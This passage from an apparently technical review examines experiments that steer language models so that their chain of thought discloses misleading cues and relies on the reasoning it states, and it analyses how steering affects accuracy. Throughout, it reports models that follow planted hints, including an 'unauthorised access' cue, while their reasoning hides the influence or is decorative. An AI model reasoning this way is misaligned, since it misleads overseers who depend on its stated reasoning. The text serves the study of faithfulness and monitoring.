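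One might get around regressions by generating the reasoning with and without steering and looking for the cue in either version. On GPQA, this would raise the 12B model's disclosure rate from 47% to 67%. However, the 4B model's rate would rise from 52% to 61% with a vector that has no net benefit, so part of the improvement comes from having two attempts. The steered reasoning also leads to its own answer, which may differ from the answer that needed explaining.

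### One vector for several cues and datasets

Nguyen and colleagues also applied each vector to the other cues and datasets. Real prompts don't come labeled with the kind of hint they contain, so a vector that worked only on the cue it came from would be of little practical use.

In settings where steering worked, it made little difference where the vector had been built. Nguyen and colleagues compared each transferred vector's effect with its effect in its original setting and with the effect of the new setting's own vector. When vectors were transferred across cues, their effects correlated at only 0.11 with their original effects, but at 0.87 with the effects of the new setting's own vectors. Across datasets, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.97. In the 12B model, for example, a vector built on BBH also worked on MMLU.

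The results for the pooled vectors support the same conclusion. In the 12B model, one vector for all four cues gained 8 points on GPQA, compared with 7 for the separate vectors. One vector for all three datasets gained 15 points with the professor cue, compared with an average of about 14 for the separate vectors.

Shared noise inflates the two high correlations. Nguyen and colleagues tested the transferred vector and the setting's own vector on the same questions and compared both with the same unsteered responses. If those responses happened to mention the cue less often than usual, both vectors would look more effective than they are. To remove this shared noise, they randomly split each setting's questions in half, measured the transferred vector's effect on one half and the setting's own vector's effect on the other, and repeated this 500 times. The average correlations fell to 0.41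 for cues and 0.75 for datasets.

Halving the data also makes each estimate noisier, which lowers the correlation even if the true effects match perfectly. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

where the reliabilities measure how well each kind of effect agrees with itself across two halves of the data. These were about as large as the observed correlations. If the observed correlation and both reliabilities are 0.41, for example, the corrected correlation is 0.41 / 0.41, or 1. The corrected figures are therefore consistent with the setting determining the whole effect. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the correction is imprecise for cues, because the true differences between cues are small compared with the noise.

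The correlations across datasets probably depend heavily on a single case. They cover three datasets in each of three models, and only the 12B model on MMLU shows a large effect. Most of the other effects are close to zero, and transfer between two settings where steering does nothing is weak evidence that the vectors generalize. The success of vectors from other datasets on MMLU is better evidence, but it covers one model and one cue, since Nguyen and colleagues didn't steer with the other cues on MMLU or BBH.

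MMLU and GPQA are hard to compare because each setting had its own layer, but the transfer results help with this problem. The appendix indicates that each vector stayed at its own layer throughout. If so, the vectors from BBH and GPQA acted on MMLU at layers 3 and 15, so layer 10, where MMLU's own vector acted, can't be the whole reason that MMLU responds so well. This argument can't be made for the unauthorised-access cue, because its own vector was the only one at a late layer.

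Good transfer could be evidence for a general disclosure direction, or perhaps almost any disturbance makes this model more likely to mention the professor on these questions. Neither the direction nor the size of the push seems to matter much. The vectors from BBH and MMLU are almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.04, and the optimised vectors are at right angles to the averaged ones. On MMLU, the gain was 28 points at α = 2.5, 26 at α = 5 and 28 at α = 7.5.

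Random changes to the wording can't fully explain the MMLU result, because they should produce similar numbers of conversions and regressions, whereas 29% of responses converted and only 3% regressed. Still, a disturbance could have a consistent side effect, such as making the model's reasoning more hesitant and so more likely to go over everything in the prompt. Adding a random vector of the same length at the same layer would be an easy way to test this. The effect's lack of change with strength could also mean that it had already levelled off below α = 2.5. Nguyen and colleagues say that they can't tell where the effect begins or levels off.

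### Whether steering makes the model follow the cue

If steering only made the model rely more on the cue, the share of responses that choose the cued option (cue use) should rise.

Steering hardly changed how often the 12B model used the cues overall. On MMLU, overall cue use went from 32% to 35%, while hidden cue use fell from 31% to 5%. Across the four GPQA cues, overall use went from 71% to 70%, and hidden use fell from 48% to 42%. The table combines these rates with the acknowledgement rates to show where the extra mentions came from. It gives the approximate number of responses in every 100 for the 12B model with the professor cue.

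| Response | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered | GPQA, unsteered | GPQA, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue and mentions it | 22 | 33 | 40 | 39 |
| Follows the cue silently | 10 | 2 | 26 | 23 |
| Chooses another answer and mentions the cue | 40 | 56 | 15 | 23 |
| Chooses another answer, no mention | 28 | 9 | 19 | 15 |

On MMLU, steering cut the number of responses that followed the cue without mentioning it from about 16 to about 3, in a test of 160 questions. This is the result that matters most to someone relying on the reasoning. But more than half of the extra mentions on MMLU, and all of them on GPQA, came from responses that didn't follow the professor. Nguyen and colleagues note that such mentions may not reflect any reliance on the cue.

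Results for the other cues on GPQA are mixed. In the 12B model, hidden cue use fell for all four cues, with the largest drop for unauthorised access, from 51% to 34%, and a drop of only 2 points for metadata. In the smaller models, the metadata vector raised hidden cue use, from 33% to 46% in the 4B model and from 36% to 50% in the 9B. The largest improvement in either smaller model was about the same size, from 38% to 24% for the professor cue in the 9B. Each percentage is based on about 50 to 100 responses, so changes of this size could easily be noise.

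The 12B model also stands out less when judged by hidden cue use. At α = 7.5, pooled over the GPQA cues, hidden cue use fell by 8 points in both Qwen (46% to 38%) and the 12B model (48% to 40%). Qwen's overall acknowledgement rose by only 3 points, so its steered responses must have mentioned the cue less often when they chose another answer. The claim that steering works only in the largest model therefore depends partly on the measure used. The 4B model got slightly worse at every strength.

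Steady cue use is good evidence that steering did not make the model much more obedient to the cue, but weaker evidence that it left the model's attention to the cue unchanged. A model that attends more to the professor's claim might check it more carefully and reject it as often as it accepts it, which would leave cue use the same. The overall rate could also stay steady if some answers switched to the cued option and others switched away from it. On 160 questions, the rise from 32% to 35% is compatible with no change or with a rise several points larger.

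Some of the GPQA answers counted as following the cue probably match it by coincidence. Nguyen and colleagues count every response that picks the cued option, whereas Zaman and Srivastava kept only the questions where a cue changed the answer. Without a cue, the 12B model gets 66% of GPQA questions wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, 22 of every 100 answers would match the cue anyway. With the professor's cue, 66 of every 100 answers are counted as following it, so a third of them could be coincidence. The same calculation for MMLU gives about 6 of 32.

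Nguyen and colleagues defend the measure by pointing out that about 80% of the Gemma models' errors on GPQA with a cue fall on the cued option, more than double the rate expected by chance. This shows that the cues strongly influence answers overall, but it doesn't identify which answers they influenced. A model that would have chosen the same answer without the cue has no influence to disclose. If steering makes it mention the cue anyway, measured hidden cue use falls without the reasoning becoming more faithful. Comparing steered answers to the same questions with and without the cue would separate the answers it influenced from those it didn't.

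Li and colleagues tried to find where in the network authority hints affect the answer. They used seven kinds of analysis, including searches for a direction in the residual stream and copying activations between runs with and without the hint, but couldn't isolate a compact mechanism. They stress that one may still exist. If the influence is spread across the network, it would make sense for a single vector to change whether the model mentions a hint while leaving the hint's effect on the answer mostly intact, as the MMLU figures suggest.

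### Hints that nobody planted

Outside experiments, the unstated influence may be a bias the model learned in training, or an answer it reached before it began to reason, rather than a hint in the prompt. No steering result so far shows that a vector built from planted hints helps a model disclose these other influences.

Some indirect evidence comes from probes. Angdembay and colleagues used FaithCoT-Bench, a collection in which human annotators had marked 1,304 chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. They also made a set of examples in which a hint changed the model's answer but the reasoning never mentioned the hint. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B answered E to an algebra problem without a hint. When given a hint towards B, the correct answer, it wrote a coherent derivation of B that looked like ordinary reasoning.

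For some models and sources, probes trained on these hint-driven responses could also detect unfaithfulness in the chains that humans had labelled, while probes trained on a more artificial set, in which the researchers instructed models to give the answer first, could not. So hint-driven reasoning seems to share something with other unfaithful reasoning. Human labels are a questionable standard, though, because they may reflect how plausible a chain seems rather than how faithful it is.

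In the same study, about 69% of the unfaithful chains led to wrong answers. Probes could detect unfaithfulness among wrong answers in Llama 3.1 8B and among right answers in Qwen 2.5 7B, but the researchers found no single direction that worked for both. This is a concern for the vectors that Nguyen and colleagues built, because their cues always pointed to a wrong option, so every response that followed one was wrong. A model that silently takes a correct answer from a hint, as Llama did with the algebra problem, is just as unfaithful, and their experiment doesn't test whether steering would make it mention the hint.

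## Steering a model to rely on the reasoning it states

There are two ways to make a model's explanation match how it reached its answer. Steering the model to mention a cue it used aims to improve the explanation, while steering it to rely on its stated reasoning aims to change how it reaches the answer.

In the copper example, suppose the model's reasoning talks about share prices and a tax on companies, but the model labels the story "world" because of the foreign place names. A more accurate report of its reasons would mention Chile and Santiago. If the model instead relied more on the reasoning it stated, that reasoning would stay the same and the label would change to "business".

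Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define the two aims separately. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. The chain is complete if

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

which means that for someone who has read the chain, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer. The chain is necessary if changing it changes the answer. Neither property implies the other, since a model can depend on reasoning that leaves out the professor.

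Jia and colleagues compared two models on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer, and the model that acknowledged the hint more often seemed to rely less on its chain of thought. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. But preventing the answer tokens from attending to the chain of thought changed the answer less in Qwen. The researchers treat this as a flaw in the masking measure, because a gradient-based measure of necessity ranked Qwen higher. With only two models, it is also possible that Qwen really did depend less on its chain of thought.

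### Editing attention heads

Ley and colleagues made an early attempt in 2024 to increase a model's reliance on its stated reasoning. They used their probes on the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to steer the 2, 4 or 8 heads that best predicted early-answering scores, with α set to 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They tested all nine combinations on AQuA (algebra problems), LogiQA (logic questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

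Without steering, the model's early-answering score was 0.63 on AQuA and 0.23 on TruthfulQA. No steering setting significantly raised the score on either dataset or on LogiQA. Ley and colleagues describe the success as minimal and report that accuracy tended to fall. The best heads and steering strengths also differed between datasets, so the experiment produced no setting to apply to a new task.

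The intervention edited only eight of the model's 1,024 heads, less than 1%. A larger intervention might have had more effect, or might have damaged the text. Ley and colleagues report that editing heads in the same way made this model's answers more truthful, so the technique can work on it.

They also tried in-context learning and fine-tuning, neither of which edits activations. For in-context learning, they put example questions with chains of thought and answers in the prompt. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on such examples. They chose the examples in eight ways, such as taking only the chains with the highest early-answering scores or only those that led to correct answers. As a baseline, they used questions with correct answers and no reasoning.

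Each cell in the table lists, in order, the early-answering score for the unmodified model, the score with answer-only examples, and the range of scores across the eight ways of choosing examples with reasoning.

| Method and model | AQuA | LogiQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context, GPT-4 | 0.49 / 0.50 / 0.48–0.52 | 0.21 / 0.25 / 0.21–0.28 | 0.04 / 0.06 / 0.04–0.11 |
| In-context, GPT-3.5 | 0.64 / 0.64 / 0.64–0.67 | 0.40 / 0.44 / 0.40–0.47 | 0.30 / 0.33 / 0.30–0.34 |
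| In-context, Llama-3 8B | 0.61 / 0.64 / 0.62–0.65 | 0.41 / 0.40 / 0.38–0.43 | 0.23 / 0.26 / 0.21–0.25 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 0.64 / 0.65 / 0.60–0.66 | 0.40 / 0.38 / 0.43–0.51 | 0.30 / 0.35 / 0.29–0.36 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3 8B | 0.61 / 0.68 / 0.57–0.67 | 0.41 / 0.65 / 0.43–0.48 | 0.23 / 0.23 / 0.24–0.31 |

Of the 72 in-context comparisons with the unmodified models, 12 show a gain that is significant at the 5% level, which is more than chance would produce. But the answer-only examples did about as well. In the 72 comparisons with them, three show a significant gain and two a significant loss, about what we would expect if the reasoning in the examples made no difference.

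Fine-tuning had one clear success, on LogiQA, where examples with reasoning raised GPT-3.5's faithfulness score from 0.40 to as much as 0.51, while answer-only examples left it at 0.38. But on the same dataset, training Llama on answers alone raised its score to 0.65, far above any score it reached with reasoning examples. Training without any reasoning seems unlikely to teach a model to reason more faithfully. Perhaps it changed Llama's immediate answers but not the conclusions of its reasoning, so the two agreed less often. Early answering can't distinguish this from greater reliance on the reasoning.

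Later steering studies report larger effects, but on different measures. Nguyen and colleagues counted mentions of a cue, and Bhan and colleagues compared the links named in explanations with links decoded from the activations. An early-answering score would not detect either improvement, so these results don't overturn the negative finding. The later studies also steered the residual stream, mostly with differences of means, whereas Ley and colleagues steered individual attention heads with probe weights. Because the studies differ in so many ways, nobody can say which difference matters.

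### Measuring how much each step matters

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is closer in aim. It scores and steers single steps of a chain of thought, treating each sentence as a step. The researchers corrupt a step by adding a random nonzero integer from −3 to 3 to the numbers in it, or delete the step if it contains no numbers. They then append "The final result is" straight after the step and record the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives after its full chain.

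Let a be that answer, s the step and C everything before it, with s′ and C′ as the corrupted versions. The researchers compute two effects:

necessity = P(a | C, s) − P(a | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(a | C′, s) − P(a | C′, s′)

The True Thinking Score (TTS) is the average of their sizes, ignoring the signs:

TTS = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

For example, a step might double-check a result the model has already worked out. Corrupting the check lowers the probability of the answer only from 0.98 to 0.96, because the earlier working still supports the answer. When the earlier working is corrupted, the probability is 0.70 if the check is intact and 0.10 if the check is corrupted too. The necessity is 0.02, the sufficiency is 0.60, and the TTS is 0.31. A test that corrupted the check only when the earlier working was intact would not have shown that the model can use the check.

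Zhao and colleagues applied the score to eleven open-weight models with 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters, mostly on mathematics problems. Most steps scored close to zero. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the steps from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average TTS of about 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. Larger models did better but still wrote many "decorative" steps, the researchers' term for steps with little measured effect. On the MATH problems, almost 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those from Kimi-K2.6, the largest model.

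One decorative passage comes from a problem about cutting the corners off a square to make a regular octagon. The model finds a side length of 4.14 inches, writes "Wait", recalculates with more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Each sentence of the check has a TTS below 0.005. In an online summary of the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues report that about 12% of the self-checking steps from the 7B Qwen model score this low, and 21% of those from a small Nemotron model.

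Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps and asking for the answer again mostly preserved accuracy, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The researchers also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on chains shortened in this way. Its reasoning on MATH shrank from 732 tokens to 488 with no loss of accuracy. (The abstract calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one third.)

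The score probably underrates early steps, because the model has to answer immediately after the step. A line that sets up an equation can shape everything the model writes afterwards but hardly change the answer it would give right away. This may partly explain why later steps score higher on average. The deletion test doesn't rule this out, since the remaining steps may already contain the results of the deleted ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal pathways.

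Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that a model's answer often settles within a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps leave its probability unchanged. Cutting the reasoning off there shortened it by up to 55% with little effect on performance. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding, because they measured the effect of corrupting a step, while Scalena and colleagues measured the effect of each original step. For example, changing a closing line from "4.14" to "6.14" could change the answer even if the original line only repeated an earlier result.

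Tests that corrupt the written reasoning can also overstate how much a model relies on it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared the usual test, which edits the written reasoning, with activation patching. Editing the text gave a faithfulness rate of 88.2%, 11.4 percentage points higher than patching gave on the same items. The gap reached 20 points on the easiest items. Under patching, Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its stated steps in longer problems, with the rate falling from 68% for two-step problems to 30% for six-step ones. Early answering and TTS also depend on changing the text, so their absolute values may be too high as well.

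### A direction for using or ignoring a step

Zhao and colleagues built each steering vector by averaging the activations at the last token of each step, and taking the difference between the mean for steps with a TTS of at least 0.9 and the mean for steps with a TTS of 0. They then added or subtracted the vector at one layer, on every token of a chosen step. All the vectors came from AMC, another mathematics competition.

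The experiment has two parts. The engagement test uses cases where the model still answers correctly after reading a corrupted step, apparently ignoring the error. The researchers add the vector to that step and count how often the answer becomes wrong. The disengagement test uses cases where a corrupted step has turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The researchers subtract the vector and count how often the correct answer returns.

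They repeated both tests with a random vector of the same length. The steering experiments on explanations and cues did not include this control. The table shows the percentage of answers that flipped at the best layer for each vector. The Qwen and Llama models are versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Model and dataset | Engagement, random vector | Engagement, TTS vector | Disengagement, random vector | Disengagement, TTS vector |
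|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, AMC | 4.0 | 55.0 | 26.9 | 55.7 |
| Llama 8B, AMC | 3.5 | 17.6 | 20.6 | 35.3 |
| Nemotron 1.5B, AMC | 4.5 | 35.7 | 45.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 2.0 | 49.8 | 30.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 5.0 | 14.0 | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron 1.5B, MATH | 21.5 | 59.5 | 44.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen 7B, AIME | 1.5 | 55.5 | 21.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama 8B, AIME | 2.5 | 38.0 | 29.4 | 47.1 |
| Nemotron 1.5B, AIME | 6.5 | 39.0 | 76.5 | 91.2 |

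In the engagement test, the TTS vector flipped an average of 40% of answers, compared with 6% for the random vector. This large effect held up on the two datasets that weren't used to build the vector. In the disengagement test, the averages were 57% for the TTS vector and 38% for the random one. The random vector therefore had two-thirds of the TTS vector's effect, although Zhao and colleagues describe the TTS vector's effect as far stronger. A random vector might work this well because almost any disturbance to a corrupted step could make its error harder to read and let the model fall back on its earlier answer. Some of the samples also seem to be small. The Nemotron figures on AIME are consistent with a total of 34 cases, in which the TTS vector would have restored 31 correct answers and the random vector 26.

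The engagement test is also weak because it counts any wrong answer, even one that doesn't follow from the planted error. If the error changes a 12 to a 14, a model that has started to use that step should give the wrong answer that 14 leads to. But a vector that merely garbled the calculation would also score well. Comparing it with a random vector doesn't fully rule this out, because later layers may be unusually sensitive to some directions. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane avoid the problem by designing each intervention to produce a known answer.

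Another experiment gives better evidence that the vector makes the model use a step. The researchers corrupted the early steps of a reasoning chain but left a correct self-check after them, then selected cases where the model ignored the check and answered wrongly. Adding the vector to the check at the best layer recovered the correct answer in about 51% of these cases. If the vector only garbled the check, it would be unlikely to do this. But the researchers report no result for a random vector in this experiment, so it isn't clear how much of the 51% is due to the vector's direction.

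The vector may work partly by changing how much the model attends to a step. Adding the vector to a step increased the model's attention to that step by an average of 193%, and subtracting it reduced attention by 32%. But when the researchers directly multiplied the attention weights by 100, only about 11% of answers flipped in the engagement test, so attention is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

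The scoring method made a large difference. The researchers built another vector by ranking steps by how much deleting them changed the model's confidence in the correct answer. It flipped an average of 6% of answers in the engagement test, no better than a random vector. Early answering also removes text, so another reason for Ley and colleagues' weak results may be that their labels were poor at identifying the reasoning the model used. This is only a guess, since they scored whole chains and steered different parts of the network.

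Zhao and colleagues also had an easier task. They steered how a model read one step of an existing chain, while Ley and colleagues wanted the model to write and follow a whole chain under steering. Using the TTS vector for a whole chain would require deciding which steps deserve more weight while the model is still reasoning, which the experiments don't test.

### When the stated reasoning is wrong

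Greater reliance improves accuracy only if the reasoning is better than what it replaces. As a simple model, suppose the answer follows the written reasoning with probability d and otherwise comes directly from the question. If the reasoning reaches the right answer with probability t and the direct route with probability m, then

accuracy = d · t + (1 − d) · m

Raising d by 0.1 changes accuracy by 0.1 × (t − m). With t = 0.7 and m = 0.5, raising d from 0.5 to 0.7 increases accuracy from 60% to 64%. With t = 0.4 and m = 0.6, the same increase in d lowers accuracy from 50% to 46%. The early-answering score would tend to rise in both cases, because more final answers would depend on text the model hadn't read at the start.

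The TTS vector makes correct answers wrong when the researchers add it to a corrupted step, and restores them when they add it to a correct check. They chose cases where these changes could happen, so the flip rates don't show how the vector would affect accuracy on ordinary questions. The rates do show that the model can rely on the text whether or not it is right.

Changing the prompt can also make a model rely more on its stated steps while lowering its accuracy. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 examples from SST-2, a set of film reviews that the model labels positive or negative. A prompt to go through the key indicators of sentiment one by one raised the share of necessary steps from 11.9% to 20.6%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. The model had already been labelling the reviews well without depending much on its steps, so relying on them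 more could raise accuracy only slightly but lower it a lot. However, the new prompt also changed the reasoning itself, so the drop can't be attributed to reliance alone.

In the same study, the researchers asked the model to explain why each step was necessary. The average number of steps it wrote rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of necessary steps barely changed, from 14.1% to 15.4%. The model's explanation of why a step is necessary is not evidence that the answer depends on that step.

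An early-answering score can also rise because steering has made the model worse at answering directly. If a model that could reach its answer without reasoning now needs the reasoning, its probability for the final answer starts lower and the score goes up, even if the reasoning and the final answer are unchanged. Checking for this would require measuring the model's accuracy without reasoning, both with and without steering.

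## What the experiments found about task accuracy

Bhan and colleagues and Alon and colleagues steered explanations written after the answer. This can't change the answer, so their experiments don't test the effect on accuracy. Steering can change the answer when the model reasons first, and Cox and colleagues flipped more than half of the answers this way. However, they were steering towards a different answer, not towards faithful reasoning. The evidence on accuracy comes mainly from Nguyen and colleagues, who steered reasoning on questions with a misleading cue, and Ley and colleagues, who edited attention heads on ordinary questions. Nguyen and colleagues found little change overall and Ley and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall, but both used too few questions to measure a small loss.

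Nguyen and colleagues report "collateral effects below 5%" in the abstract of *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*. They describe these effects as regressions, and the abstract doesn't mention accuracy, so the figure isn't a limit on lost accuracy.

### Accuracy on questions with a misleading cue

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that steering had little effect on accuracy. The table gives their GPQA results for contrastive vectors at α = 5. Each cell lists the accuracy without steering (in per cent), then how much steering changed accuracy and degeneracy (in percentage points). The unsteered accuracies seem to be for all the questions, but the changes are for the test questions only.

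| Cue | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 / not tested | 73 / not tested | 34 / not tested |
| Professor | 20 / +3 / +4 | 61 / −3 / +1 | 15 / +1 / +5 |
| Metadata | 26 / −4 / +2 | 68 / +4 / +1 | 11 / +1 / +5 |
| Grading code | 8 / −3 / +7 | 28 / −6 / +8 | 14 / −1 / +4 |
| Unauthorised access | 4 / 0 / +3 | 40 / −4 / +1 | 8 / +3 / +4 |

Accuracy rose in five settings, fell in six and stayed level in one. The average change was a loss of less than one point.

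The Gemma results mean little, because the cues had already pushed both models' accuracy to 26% or lower, and guessing on these four-option questions would give 25%. With the unauthorised-access cue, the 12B model gets only 8% right, so its accuracy can hardly fall further. A vector that disrupted its reasoning enough to make it choose at random would raise its accuracy to 25%. The 3-point gain in this setting could therefore come from better reasoning or from slight disruption.

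Qwen's results are more informative because it gets 28% to 68% of the questions right even with a cue. With steering, its accuracy fell for three of the four cues, and the average change across all four was a drop of about 2 points. The largest drop, 6 points, was with the grading code, which also had the largest rise in degenerate responses.

The largest fall in accuracy that Nguyen and colleagues report was on MMLU, where the 12B model's accuracy with the professor cue dropped by 7 points. On BBH it rose by 1 point. Steering also worked best on MMLU, where it raised acknowledgement by 26 points. Cue use rose by only 3 points, so the other 4 points or so of the fall must have gone to wrong options that the professor had not suggested. If this isn't noise, the vector made the model's own reasoning slightly worse.

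The vector built from all three datasets lowered the 12B model's accuracy by 2 points. This is about the same as the average change from the three separate vectors, so the combined vector may not be less harmful and could have caused a similar loss on MMLU.

### How small a loss these experiments could detect

As with acknowledgement, the precision of a measured change depends on how many answers flip. If G is the share that go from wrong to right, L the share that go from right to wrong, and n the number of questions, then

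95% interval = ±1.96 · √((G + L − (G − L)²) / n)

The 12B model's GPQA test with the professor cue had 139 questions. If 10% of the answers flipped, in roughly equal numbers each way, the interval around the change in accuracy would be ±5.3 points, so a measured change of zero would be consistent with a true loss of 5 points. Nguyen and colleagues don't report G and L for accuracy, and more than 10% of the answers may have flipped, given that 38% of the responses in the same test changed in whether they mentioned the cue. The table shows how the interval depends on the number of questions and the share of answers that flip, when the flips roughly cancel out.

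| Questions | 10% flip | 20% flip | 30% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139 | ±5.3 | ±7.4 | ±9.1 |
| 160 | ±4.9 | ±6.9 | ±8.5 |
| 547 | ±2.7 | ±3.7 | ±4.6 |
| 1,000 | ±2.0 | ±2.8 | ±3.4 |
| 4,000 | ±1.0 | ±1.4 | ±1.7 |

The 7-point loss on MMLU, measured on 160 questions, is distinguishable from zero if no more than about 20% of the answers switched between correct and incorrect. However, it is the worst of fourteen results (the twelve in the GPQA table, plus the 12B model on BBH and MMLU). Even if steering had no effect, at least one of fourteen independent 95% confidence intervals would exclude zero about half the time.

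The GPQA changes also look much like noise. Their standard deviation is 3.1 points, and chance alone would produce about 2.7 if 10% of answers flipped. Qwen's average loss of 2 points comes from 547 responses, so at the same flip rate, the true effect could range from a loss of about 5 points to a very slight gain. The real uncertainty is probably a little larger, because many GPQA questions recur with different cues.

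"Little effect" fairly describes the measured changes, but a loss of several points is still possible. The 12B model beats the 4B model by 12 points on MMLU without a cue, so a 5-point loss would cancel nearly half the gain from tripling the model's size.

### Looping and incoherent responses

Nguyen and colleagues report that steering raised degeneracy by 2 to 3 points on average. The increase averages nearly 4 points across the twelve GPQA settings in the table. The reported average may be lower because it also includes the vectors pooled across cues or datasets, which average about 2 points.

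Part of the rise in degenerate responses may come from the filter that dropped questions with degenerate unsteered responses, because it sets the unsteered rate to zero. In a typical GPQA setting, the filter removed about 34 of 448 questions, or 8%. For some of the remaining questions, any small change to the text could presumably have started a loop. Judging by test set sizes, the filter removed the most questions for Qwen with the grading code, and the next most for Gemma-3 4B with the same cue. These two settings also had the largest rises under steering. Rerunning the models without steering on slightly reworded prompts would show how much of the rise comes from the filter.

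The Qwen and Gemma figures aren't directly comparable because only Qwen ran with a presence penalty, which makes a model less likely to repeat tokens. The penalty may be why three of Qwen's four increases were only 1 point.

Degenerate responses can also hide a loss of accuracy, because responses without a final answer are excluded from the calculation instead of counted as wrong. Suppose a model gets 65% of questions right. Under steering, 4% of its responses loop without reaching an answer, and it still gets 65% of the rest right. Its reported accuracy stays at 65%, but only 62.4% of all its responses are now correct.

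The effect is probably small in these experiments, since the judge found a final answer in 97.3% of steered responses and 97.2% of unsteered ones. This comparison is slightly biased toward steering, though, because the unsteered total seems to include the looping responses that the filter later removed.

### Why accuracy with a cue can't stand in for ordinary accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues tested steering only on prompts that contained a cue. They measured accuracy without a cue only in the unsteered models. Most questions people ask don't contain a misleading cue, and a steering vector that is always on would affect the model's answers to those questions too.

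Before steering, the 12B model gets 81% of MMLU questions right without a cue, 65% with the professor cue and 41% with the metadata cue. Its knowledge is the same in all three cases. Accuracy with a cue therefore combines the model's ability with its resistance to being misled. As a simple model, suppose that the cue captures a share u of the answers, which are then always wrong, and that the model answers the rest with its ordinary accuracy k:

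accuracy with a cue = (1 − u) · k

With k = 0.81, the observed 65% corresponds to a u of about 0.20. Suppose steering makes the model more sceptical of the professor, which halves u to 0.10, but also damages its reasoning, which lowers k to 0.72. Accuracy with the cue is still 65%, even though ordinary accuracy has fallen by 9 points.

The opposite error is also possible, because steering could lower accuracy with the cue without harming accuracy on ordinary questions. If steering drew the model's attention to the professor and raised u to 0.28, accuracy with the cue would fall to 58%, a loss as large as the one on MMLU. The small rise in cue use suggests that this does not fully explain the MMLU loss, but only a test without cues could determine this.

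A vector that makes a model more likely to mention hints might also make it mention a hint that isn't there and then reason from it. Tests can reveal this risk only if they include prompts without a hint.

### Accuracy on ordinary questions

Ley and colleagues steered on prompts without cues, and describe the result of editing heads as "a drop in accuracy with a marginal gain in faithfulness". No combination of heads and strength improved both accuracy and faithfulness on both AQuA and TruthfulQA. On LogiQA, some combinations raised accuracy. The most faithful combination was not always the most accurate one. The results therefore show no steady rate at which stronger edits trade accuracy for faithfulness.

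The measurements are also rough. For their other methods, Ley and colleagues report accuracy with an error of about ±5 points, which implies roughly 100 questions per dataset if it is a standard error. If the head-editing tests were the same size and 10% of answers switched between right and wrong, the 95% interval on a change in accuracy would be about ±6 points. They also report the unedited model's accuracy on AQuA as 49% when discussing head editing but 43% in the tables for the other methods, so the choice of baseline alone could create or remove a 6-point loss.

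A trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness may also result partly from the way the early-answering score works, since the score is low whenever a model can answer without its reasoning. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4 gets 90% of questions right and scores 0.04 for faithfulness, while Llama gets 56% right and scores 0.23. Ley and colleagues note that GPT-4 is no more accurate on this dataset with reasoning than without it.

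Head editing barely made the reasoning more faithful, so the drop in accuracy it caused is weak evidence of how much a more effective vector would reduce accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues' MMLU vector was effective, but they never tested it on questions without a cue. Neither experiment shows how steering affects ordinary accuracy when it clearly makes a model disclose more.

### Text classification

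There is hardly any evidence on how steering affects accuracy in text classification. None of the faithfulness experiments described so far reports classification accuracy with steering, though the abstract of *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* doesn't name its tasks. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* steers reasoning on classification tasks, such as deciding whether two questions are similar or whether a social interaction is acceptable. But the steering there is meant to change the model's answer, so a loss of accuracy would be a sign that it worked.

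The closest evidence comes from a study of moral reasoning, *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026). Models chose the more moral of two actions, made yes-or-no moral judgements, and rated social situations on a five-point scale, reasoning in four steps before giving a label. Some responses relied mainly on one ethical framework throughout, such as utilitarianism, and others switched between frameworks. The researchers built a vector from the difference between the two groups and added it to the activations while the model reasoned. This steers for consistency, not faithfulness, but it shows how steering the reasoning before a label can affect classification accuracy.

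The table shows the percentage accuracy of responses that were consistent before steering and of those that switched. The last column is the average across the groups, weighted by size.

| Model | α | Consistent | Switching | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0 | 62.3 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 4 | 63.0 | 67.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 10 | 64.7 | 64.9 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 54.6 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
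| Qwen2.5 72B | 4 | 64.8 | 61.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5 | 62.2 | 58.3 | 59.8 |

Steering seems to raise accuracy by 3 to 10 points, but the unsteered runs used the models' original weights, while the steered runs used weights compressed to 4 bits each to save memory. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the 4-bit models without steering, so their results can't separate the effect of steering from the effect of compression.

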